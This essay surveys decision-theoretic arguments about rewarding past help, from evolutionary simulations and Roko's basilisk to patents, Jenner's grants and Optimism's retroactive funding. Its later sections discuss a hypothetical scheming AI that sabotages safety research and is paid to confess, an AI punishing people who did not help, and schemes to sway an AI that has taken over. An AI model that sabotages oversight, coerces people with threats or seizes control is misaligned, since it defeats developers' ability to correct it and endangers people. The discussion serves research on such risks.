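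The helper will not meet the payer again, so repeated play can't help her. She has negotiating power while he still needs her, as Parfit's driver does in the desert. Whether she can predict him well enough is much less certain.

### Adopters in an evolving population

If adopters generally do better than other agents, they might eventually outnumber them. Topper tested this by simulating a population of 10,000 agents who played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators got 7 each, and two defectors got 4 each. If only one agent defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time.

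The population began with equal numbers of three types. Topper used agents who always defect to represent CDT. In the first generation, the expected payoffs per game were:

| Type | What it does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | Cooperates only if the signal identifies another FDT agent | 6.8 |
| CDT agent | Always defects | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | Always cooperates | 3.1 |

In each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and removed 1%, favouring low earners. It also gave 0.1% of agents a new type at random. FDT agents came to dominate, and also did well in six further runs with random payoffs. But when the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to dominate when it was right about 65% of the time.

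FDT agents also won when CDT agents made up 90% of the population at the start, though it took longer. Topper reports that the FDT agents began cooperating with one another only when the two groups were about equal in size, and that without random changes of type the ratio stayed at about nine to one. This suggests that the random changes brought the FDT agents up to equal numbers, since an FDT agent who always defects earns no more than a CDT agent. Real adopters who start as a small minority may not have random changes to increase their numbers.

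The second game was Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. With prizes of $10,000 and $1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent expects $9,910 and a CDT agent $1,100. FDT agents took over quickly, even when every agent started as a CDT agent. When Topper randomized the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs, and in all three the predictor was right at least 68.9% of the time.

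In the third game, everyone picked a number from 0 to 100 and tried to guess two thirds of the average. Some agents guessed at random. FDT agents assumed that others of their type would pick the same number as they did, while CDT agents left other CDT agents out of their calculations. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The random guessers eventually nearly vanished, leaving a population of about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents. Both groups then guessed 0, so neither had an advantage. Topper concedes that the CDT agents in this game were rather shallow, since CDT agents could model each other.

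These results show that cooperative agents do well if others can recognise and reward them. Defenders of CDT already accept this about Newcomb's problem, but deny that it makes one-boxing rational. The simulations also assume how well a helper can recognise someone who will repay her, which is what she most needs to know. In the hitchhiker-like game, the predictors always reward the right policy and are not part of the evolving population, so Topper's model can't show whether helpers like them would appear or survive.

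Agents also cannot disguise themselves. Suppose instead that a defector could give off the same signals as an FDT agent, and that it entered a population of FDT agents who cooperate whenever they see those signals. The defector would get 10 in 90% of its games and 4 in the rest, an average of 9.4, while the FDT agents would get 6.7 from one another. The disguise would therefore spread until FDT agents stopped trusting the signals.

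### Punishing people who did not help

An agent that can encourage help by being willing to reward it later might also encourage it by being willing to punish people who don't help. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known about the dangers it could prevent but hadn't given all their spare income to the cause. People who foresaw this would give more. *Roko's basilisk*, a reference page about the episode, explains that the idea is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people at risk.

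Roko meant this as an argument against building that kind of AI. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which drew far more attention to it. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, outsiders then wrongly assumed that LessWrong's readers believed the argument. Most readers who commented had rejected it.

A CDT agent would not carry out the punishment, because doing so can't change what people already did. An LDT agent might, but only if people's decisions had depended on whether it would. Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth, including himself, knows enough about such an AI for their decisions to depend on this, even if they tried. The AI would also prefer that people believe in the punishment without it having to carry it out.

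These objections apply equally to rewards. If nobody can model a future AI well enough to have good reason to fear its punishments, nobody has good reason to count on its rewards either. Anyone who rejects Roko's argument on these grounds should also doubt Leake's argument when the reward would come from an AI.

Threats have a further problem, because people have good reason to ignore them. A helper benefits if a payer knows that she responds to rewards, since he then has a reason to offer them. But if a blackmailer knows that she responds to threats, he has a reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky therefore recommends accepting every trade that benefits both sides and ignoring blackmail.

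We can adapt the payer's inequality to show why this works. Suppose that an AI comes into existence with probability w if it would punish nobody, and with probability w + t if it would punish people who didn't help. If punishing them uses up a share k of its resources, the threat is worthwhile only when

(w + t) × (1 − k) > w

If people ignore the threat, t is 0 and any punishment is a waste. If the threat provokes opposition, t could even be negative. One commenter told Roko that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the organisation building the AI, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

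But k might be tiny for a superintelligence, and then t could be tiny too. A threat that works also takes fewer resources than a reward, since the AI doesn't have to punish people who obey. The defence therefore depends on people not responding to what the AI would actually do. Someone who gives money out of fear of an imagined cruel AI isn't responding in this sense, because she would give just as much if the real AI were going to be kind. The real AI therefore gains nothing by being cruel.

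An adopter tries to be someone it is useless to threaten, so an FDT agent refuses to pay blackmail. The researcher would not release the virus if she foresaw a refusal, because releasing it would cost her $150 million too.

Rewards and threats can be hard to tell apart. Arbital suggests that a threat means being ready to harm yourself to harm someone else, relative to what you would both do without bargaining. A selfish payer who gives nothing to people who didn't help is not threatening them, because he would have kept his money anyway. But suppose an AI wants everyone to have a fair share of the future, as Leake hopes. Leaving some people out to encourage help would then be a threat, because the AI would be acting against its own goals to harm them.

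### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

Even when both sides want a bargain, one may try to take nearly all of the gains. In the ultimatum game, played only once, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If she accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers her $1.

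She could instead refuse anything below $5. A proposer who foresaw this would offer $5. But if he honestly thought $4.99 was fair and offered it, they would both get nothing because of a one-cent disagreement.

Yudkowsky's solution is to accept low offers some of the time, but not often enough to make them profitable. Suppose that the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer offers $4. He keeps $6 if she accepts. If she accepts with probability p, he does worse than he would by offering $5 when

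6 × p < 5

p < 5/6 ≈ 83.3%

She therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6, say 83%. He then expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, and she expects 0.83 × $4 = $3.32, which is much better than refusing outright. The same reasoning gives a limit of 5/(10 − q) for any offer q below $5:

| Offer | Accept with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
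| $4 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

She only makes sure that the proposer can't gain by pretending to have a different idea of what is fair. She isn't trying to punish him, since he may really have one.

A helper could use the same method. Suppose she alone can raise a payer's chance of winning from 10% to 12%, and she thinks an eighth of the fortune would be a fair reward. If he would pay this, her help gains him 0.12 × 7/8 − 0.10 = 0.005 of a fortune on average. If he would pay only a tenth, her help gains him 0.12 × 9/10 − 0.10 = 0.008, so in that case she should help with a probability just under 5/8. She can do this only if she can foresee whether he would pay and how much, and it influences him only if he knows that she decides this way.

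### When the other side has already committed

A proposer might try to gain an advantage by making a $1 offer that he can't change. The responder might commit beforehand to refusing any offer below $9. If both do this, both get nothing. Each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done, and Arbital calls the result "precommitment warfare".

One proposed answer is to ignore who committed first. The responder accepts $4 with a probability just under 5/6 whether or not the proposer can still change his offer, so the proposer gains nothing by making it irrevocable.

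The game of chicken shows how this works when more is at stake. Two drivers race towards each other. If one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and get −100 each. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, and would then expect 2 each. Suppose that one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver expects

0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × (−100) = 1.85

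He would have done better to agree to the coin toss. The driver who usually swerves expects −3.97, which is bad but much better than the −100 she would get by never giving way.

However, she must know the payoffs quite precisely. If she swerved 98% of the time, the committed driver would expect 2.9 and would be better off for committing. Other people's behaviour matters too. If half of all drivers always swerve and the rest swerve 97% of the time, someone who commits expects an average of about 3.4, so he is still better off committing. And if the other driver's commitment never depended on what she would do, risking a crash does not deter him.

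There is also no agreed way to decide what is fair. An agent could change its own goals so that it enjoyed carrying out its threats, and then claim that they weren't threats. According to Arbital, deriving fairness from first principles and proving that LDT agents would ignore blackmail are both open problems.

This is a serious difficulty for helpers who fear for their own lives. Suppose a payer visibly commits to giving them nothing. To make sure he doesn't gain from this, they would sometimes have to refuse to help, which would increase the risk of the disaster they fear. If they aren't willing to refuse, he gets their help without giving anything in return.

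### Whether capable agents would come to agree

Supporters of LDT can reply that capable agents will eventually accept the right theory. Habryka's 70% estimate that future civilisations will reward past conduct rests partly on this hope. The hope has some basis, because a CDT agent who expects to face predictors wants to stop following CDT. Arbital reports the view that no advanced AI would use CDT "for longer than 500 milliseconds".

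A CDT agent that modified itself would become a Son-of-CDT agent, not an LDT agent. Yudkowsky concludes that agents can end up in more than one stable state, and that an AI that improves itself won't necessarily arrive at the theory people would want it to have. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that an agent has good reason to get better at hitting its present target, but that this doesn't give it a reason to change the target.

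More intelligent agents might still disagree, because each theory passes its own tests. A CDT agent argues that taking both boxes dominates taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this only restates CDT's way of imagining alternatives, and that FDT has its own version of dominance, under which one-boxing wins. Arbital accepts that an agent built to follow only CDT would not be persuaded by any of the arguments for LDT.

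It isn't enough for a theory to recommend itself either. Arbital's example is alphabetical decision theory, which tells agents to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It recommends itself over both causal and logical decision theory.

According to Arbital, someone who adopted CDT because it seemed intuitive could still change her mind after comparing it with LDT. Some will, but Joyce and other philosophers have thought about Newcomb's problem for decades and still defend CDT. Training can also move an AI towards or away from CDT. Kimi, for example, came to favour CDT after it was trained by playing prisoner's dilemmas against itself.

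Some people who favour CDT wouldn't build an AI that always follows it. One commenter distinguished between which acts are rational and which decision procedure it is rational to build into a machine. A winner who accepts CDT might therefore build an AI that keeps unenforceable bargains. But if he chooses the design for its causal effects, he has reason to make the AI keep bargains only with people whose forecasts depend on that design. He has no reason to make it repay people who helped him before he designed it.

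Another commenter was more than 99% sure that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would bring about a good future. Such an agent could do this without ever repaying an early helper, unless repaying them was one of its goals.

The timing of the payer's change of mind also matters. Suppose he follows CDT until he wins and then becomes convinced that LDT is right. He asks whether his early helpers would have refused to help if he had been going to keep everything. If they judged him by the views he held at the time, they expected him to keep everything and helped him anyway. His new theory gives him no more reason to repay them than his old one did, unless they somehow foresaw that he would change his mind.

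## Paying for past help without relying on the theory

A payer who rejects logical decision theory, or accepts it only after he has won, may still have another reason to repay his helpers. Governments face a similar problem when they promise to reward work that others must do first.

### Cancelling a patent after the invention

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic statement of the problem in economics. One of its examples is patents. A patent lets an inventor charge high prices for some years, so fewer people benefit from the invention than if anyone could copy it. Once the invention exists, the government can do more good by refusing to protect it. But if inventors expect this, they won't spend money on inventing.

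Suppose a new drug costs $40 million to develop. With a patent, the inventor earns $60 million from it and patients gain $50 million, a total of $110 million. Without one, she earns nothing and patients gain $140 million.

| Government's policy | Does she develop the drug? | Total gain, less the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the patent | Yes | $70 million |
| Cancel it once the drug exists | No, if she foresees this | $0 |

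Honouring patents is the better policy, yet once she has developed the drug, cancelling her patent would raise the total gain by $30 million.

Kydland and Prescott state the general problem for two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and S the overall benefit to society. People's first decision, x₁, depends on the policy they expect later, π₂. Their second, x₂, depends on x₁ and on both policies. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given, so it sets

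(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan has an extra term:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The factor ∂x₁/∂π₂ measures how much people's earlier decisions depend on the later policy. In the case of a helper and a payer, this is the helper's sensitivity. If it is zero, the government loses nothing by choosing afresh, just as a payer loses nothing by keeping everything if his helpers would have helped anyway. Kydland and Prescott say that the problem arises even if people can only partly predict the policy.

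The same problem can also make a government too generous. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. The government could announce that it will never build flood defences there, but people foresee that it will want to protect their houses once they are built, so they build them anyway.

According to the background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, this time consistency problem affects many policy decisions. Kydland and Prescott propose following rules instead of choosing the best policy each time. This resembles FDT, except that they don't say a policymaker who is free to break a rule has a reason to keep it. They find it hard to fault someone who does what is best in the current situation. They think the problem is that nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect what people did earlier.

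### Law, reputation and repeated dealing

The law can protect rewards for past help. An inventor can defend her patent in court, and a government that wants to cancel it may have to change the law, which takes time and gives opponents a chance to object.

A government that expects to need more inventions also has a reason of its own to honour the patent. Suppose that inventors would never trust it again if it cancelled one, and that after each invention there is a chance d that somebody has another idea as good as the drug. Cancelling gains $30 million now. Honouring the patent preserves later gains worth $70 million × d/(1 − d) on average. It is therefore better to honour the patent when

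70 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 30

d ≥ 0.3

A CDT government would keep its promise under these conditions, because breaking it would cause later inventors to stay away. This holds even if they have never dealt with the government, as long as they hear what it did.

The payer in the opening story has no such reason. No court has power over him, and he needs no more help, so d is zero. He could have created a reason earlier, for example by giving his helpers shares in the venture while courts still had power over him. But the shares would protect them only if his victory left property rights intact.

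### Jenner and Harrison

Kwa doubted that people often receive large material rewards for good they have already done. Edward Jenner, the English doctor who introduced vaccination against smallpox, is an exception. He published his findings in 1798, and the House of Commons first considered rewarding him in 1802, according to Wellcome Collection's *Claim for reward for vaccination discovery*. A magazine report indexed in Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical's *Proceedings in Parliament* records that a Commons committee voted him £10,000 on 2 June.

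In 1807, after a favourable report from the College of Physicians, the chancellor of the exchequer, Spencer Perceval, proposed paying Jenner another £10,000. UK Parliament's record of the debate includes the argument that members could estimate the discovery's value from the lives it had saved and the reduced cost of hospitals. The MP Edward Morris moved to double the sum, and his amendment passed by thirteen votes, according to History Weblog's *Jenner Introduces Vaccination* (2018). Jenner received £30,000 in all.

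Parliament had promised him nothing when he made his discovery, and there is little reason to think he made it because he foresaw the grants. Even someone who expected Parliament to be grateful could hardly have predicted the amount, since the second grant would have been half as large if seven members had changed sides in 1807.

The grants may have done more to encourage other people. In *Thomas Beddoes to the Editors of The Medical and Physical Journal*, the physician Beddoes complained in June 1802 that the proposed sum was far too small, and linked the size of such rewards to whether people would share later discoveries. This is an argument from reputation, since Parliament would still want discoveries after it had paid Jenner.

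John Harrison's reward, by contrast, had been promised in advance. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding longitude at sea. Harrison, a clockmaker, spent decades building timekeepers accurate enough to do it. The officials in charge of the prize awarded him half of it in 1765 but disputed his right to the rest. Parliament granted him another £8,750 in 1773.

The prize plausibly motivated Harrison's work, since he knew about it and was trying to meet its conditions. But although an Act of Parliament had established the prize, he still depended on officials who could decide, after he had done the work, that he hadn't fully earned the money. A helper who can rely only on her own forecast is in a much weaker position.

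### Optimism's retroactive funding

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, tried to make payment for past work routine. It reserved about 859 million of its OP tokens for people whose work had already proved useful. Optimism argues that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be.

*RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, a compilation by members of the group LamprosDAO, gives the sums and the number of voters:

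| Round | Work rewarded | Sum | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early contributions to the network | $1 million | 24 |
| 2 | Shared software, tools and education | 10 million OP | 74 |
| 3 | Four broad categories | 30 million OP | 146 |
| 4 | Applications | 10 million OP | 133 |
| 5 | Shared software | 8 million OP | 111 |
| 6 | Governance | 2.4 million OP | 178 |
| 7 | Applications and developer tools | Up to 16 million OP | Voted on formulas, not projects |

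The first round paid for work that people had done before any formal incentive existed. Developers could then see that more rounds were likely, which gave even a CDT developer a reason to do work that voters might reward. By the seventh round, voters chose a formula at the start, and applicants' results determined their rewards each month. This was closer to paying by results than to rewarding people who had expected nothing.

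It is much less clear whether the payments led to more useful work. OSO, a group that helped to evaluate the programme, reviewed rounds 2 to 5 in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. It reports that the largest rounds turned into popularity contests and that it had no data yet showing that paying retroactively gives better results. In round 5, voters tended to give every project a little, which rewarded teams for splitting their work into several small projects.

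For the seventh round, evaluators interviewed dozens of application developers. Growing teams often said the money was decisive in hiring people or expanding their best projects. Established projects rarely changed their plans because of it, so a payer who only wants to encourage work mostly wastes the money it gives them.

The round's financial results don't show whether the funding worked. The value of users' assets in the projects rose by about $800 million in the first half of 2025, but without the two largest gainers it would have fallen by $235 million. Funded projects did better than unfunded ones over the same months, and the network did better than its rival Arbitrum. But teams that expected to score well were more likely to apply, so the funded projects may have been stronger from the start. For a fairer comparison, the evaluators suggested funding a random half of the projects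 that barely qualified and tracking both halves.

Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* recommended cutting the budget from 16 million to 5 million OP, partly because the programme had not yet proved effective. In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* announced a pause of at least twelve months and said the organisation might use the reserved tokens for other purposes. According to *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026), the programme had committed 81.4 million OP by August, less than a tenth of the reserve, and expected to release none in the following year. The voters' assembly that allocated the rewards has also stopped work indefinitely, as *Governance Update #12* explains.

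Someone who built a useful tool in 2025 in the hope of a reward in 2026 therefore had no claim to one. The reserve still existed, but no one was obliged to spend it on her. A separate dispute shows how little protection a reserve gives. In August 2026, Optimism voted to redirect 546.9 million tokens that it had set aside for users. Some delegates said Optimism had promised users these tokens, according to a report carried by LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

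### Promising to pay an AI

People could also repay an AI for its help. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly wants something its developers don't. It sabotages safety research when it can, but it has less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting control of the future. A more capable AI will soon replace it and may not share its goals. The first AI might therefore do better by helping people than by waiting for its successor to take over.

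The proposed deal works like this:

1. The developers give money to a foundation, which must use it to further that particular AI's interests.
2. In return, the AI stops its sabotage, shows how it is dangerous and reports any security flaws it knows about.
3. The developers train the AI on documents about the deal, so that it keeps to the terms in other conversations.
4. The foundation lets the AI direct some of the money as soon as people can check its work. The rest stays invested until better tools can show whether it kept its side.

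The AI has good reasons to doubt that it will be paid. It can't sue, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It may forget the negotiation, while the company remembers everything it revealed. Once the AI has confessed, the company has what it wanted and can retrain the AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* also points out that developers often put AIs in invented situations to see what they do. A genuine offer may therefore look like another test.

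A larger reward can make up for some of this doubt. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that people will pay, it needs a reward worth more than ten times what it gives up. But Redwood Research warns that an implausibly large offer may be harder to believe.

A foundation helps because the AI has to trust the foundation's trustees rather than the company. The developers can also set the money aside in advance, and build a record of kept promises by making small, immediate payments for help they can check immediately. Transformer describes another proposal, in which companies would attach an "honest" tag to genuine offers and never use it in tests. They would also compensate AIs they had deceived during safety evaluations.

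If an AI can tell real offers from fake ones, its developers have a reason to make real ones. This is Parfit's hitchhiker with the AI as the driver. But the foundation gives the AI some protection even if the AI is a poor judge of people. The foundation's trustees can pay because the law requires them to, whatever they think about decision theory.

By late 2026, actual commitments were much more modest. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, let the language model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks. In some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed the model's behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish. The experiment is evidence that people can keep a small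 promise to an AI, but it didn't test a promise that they would have to keep years later.

Anthropic has also committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a company needs to run a model again. Some models might want this, if models want anything. But the commitment doesn't depend on whether a model cooperated, so it gives models no reason to cooperate.

### Rewarding an AI that may be in a simulation

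A more speculative proposal concerns an AI that has taken over and no longer needs anything from people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007.

Suppose some civilisations survive the arrival of superintelligence and run detailed simulations of worlds in which an AI seems to have taken over. If the simulated AI leaves its makers one planet, the survivors give it ten real planets to use as it likes. An AI that takes over in the real world can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations.

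If the AI thinks that it is simulated with probability s, sparing its makers gains it ten planets with probability s and costs it one planet with probability 1 − s. It should spare them when

10 × s > 1 − s

s > 1/11 ≈ 9.1%

One defender of the idea supposes that half of all civilisations survive and that each survivor runs two simulations. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one, so an AI that can't tell which it is should think it is simulated with probability 2/3. If sparing its makers gains it 10 planets when it is simulated and loses it 1 when it is real, it gains 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 1 ≈ 6.3 planets on average.

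This can motivate even a CDT agent to spare its makers, because if it is in a simulation, doing so causes the survivors to reward it. The survivors can also see exactly what each simulated AI does, so they don't have to guess which ones deserve a reward.

Soares thinks the plan would fail. He sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness, when they could as easily reward an AI for making paperclips efficiently. He also expects an AI to recognise the real world, for example because it contains far more computing power than people could put into a simulation. This second objection is strong against simulations that people might run today, but weaker if the simulators are themselves superintelligent.

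The amount people ask for also matters. Suppose they want half the universe and offer the AI an extra hundredth as a reward. Soares calculates that the AI ends up with 0.51 of a universe if it agrees and a whole one if it refuses. This isn't an argument against asking for a single planet.

Soares also argued that the survivors would have to guess what kinds of AI had taken over elsewhere, and that they could simulate only a tiny fraction of the many possibilities. A real AI should therefore think it very unlikely that anyone is simulating an AI like it. The defender replied that the AI doesn't know which kinds are common in the real world either, so it can't use the details of its own situation to judge whether it is simulated. Neither convinced the other, and they discussed a $100 bet on what independent judges would say.

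### Seventy-five coin tosses

The survivors might also be other versions of us. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight equal to that outcome's probability. If humanity survives in some branches, people there could pay AIs in the branches where it doesn't. An AI that cares about all branches would count each payment in proportion to the weight of the branch where people make it.

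Soares asks what happens if survival would have taken 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The surviving branches then have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵ compared with the rest:

2⁷⁵ = 2⁵ × (2¹⁰)⁷ = 32 × 1,024⁷ ≈ 3.8 × 10²²

2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³

Soares concludes that the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for everyone else, even if they gave away all they had. What they could offer is a tiny part of what the AI controls, though the exact figure depends on how much is within reach. If there are 10²² stars, as one participant in these discussions assumed, they could offer the equivalent of about a quarter of a star. If one star system is 10⁻²⁴ of the total, as Soares assumes elsewhere, they could offer about 26 star systems.

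The number 75 is only an illustration. More importantly, even if we should be 20% confident that humanity will survive, that doesn't mean it survives in 20% of branches. Perhaps making AI safe is either easy enough that nearly every branch succeeds or so hard that nearly every branch fails, and we don't know which. Soares compares this to the speed of light: we might assign a probability above one in a billion to something being able to exceed it, but we don't expect one photon in every billion to do so.

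### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt replies that humanity could look for help beyond its own branches. Many civilisations may be about as competent as ours seems to be, and just as unsure whether they will survive. They would all gain from agreeing, before they find out, that the survivors will pay AIs to spare the others. He compares this to buying health insurance at ten, before you know whether you will become a smoker. He thinks more than one in a thousand of these civilisations would probably survive, even if making AI safe turns out to be very hard.

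Soares works through an example. Suppose that each survivor contributes a millionth of its resources, that one civilisation in a thousand survives, and that dealing with distant AIs makes everything a thousand times more expensive. The AIs would still receive enough to leave each lost civilisation

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

of its universe. A trillionth of the reachable universe would be an enormous amount for the people of one planet.

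But Soares doubts that the pool would be so healthy. If the problem is too hard for a civilisation like ours, it is probably too hard for most others like it, and almost everyone in the pool will need rescuing. More competent civilisations might see us as an insurer would see a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. They could find better uses for their resources, and the AI might get better offers from somebody else. He thinks it more likely that kind aliens would buy stored copies of human minds from the AI as charity rather than insurance.

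Greenblatt answers that we aren't asking more competent civilisations to take pity on us. Soares himself estimates that humanity has perhaps a 15% chance of surviving, so as far as we know now, we might well end up paying.

The survivors would still need a reason to pay. The AI can follow CDT, but a CDT civilisation that has already survived would see no gain in paying, because nothing it does now can affect an AI in another branch. To pay, a civilisation would have to be bound by an earlier commitment it could no longer escape, or be updateless, like Parfit's traveller when he pays the driver. Soares expects that some competent civilisations would pay without having promised to, but he doubts they would spend much of the money on us.
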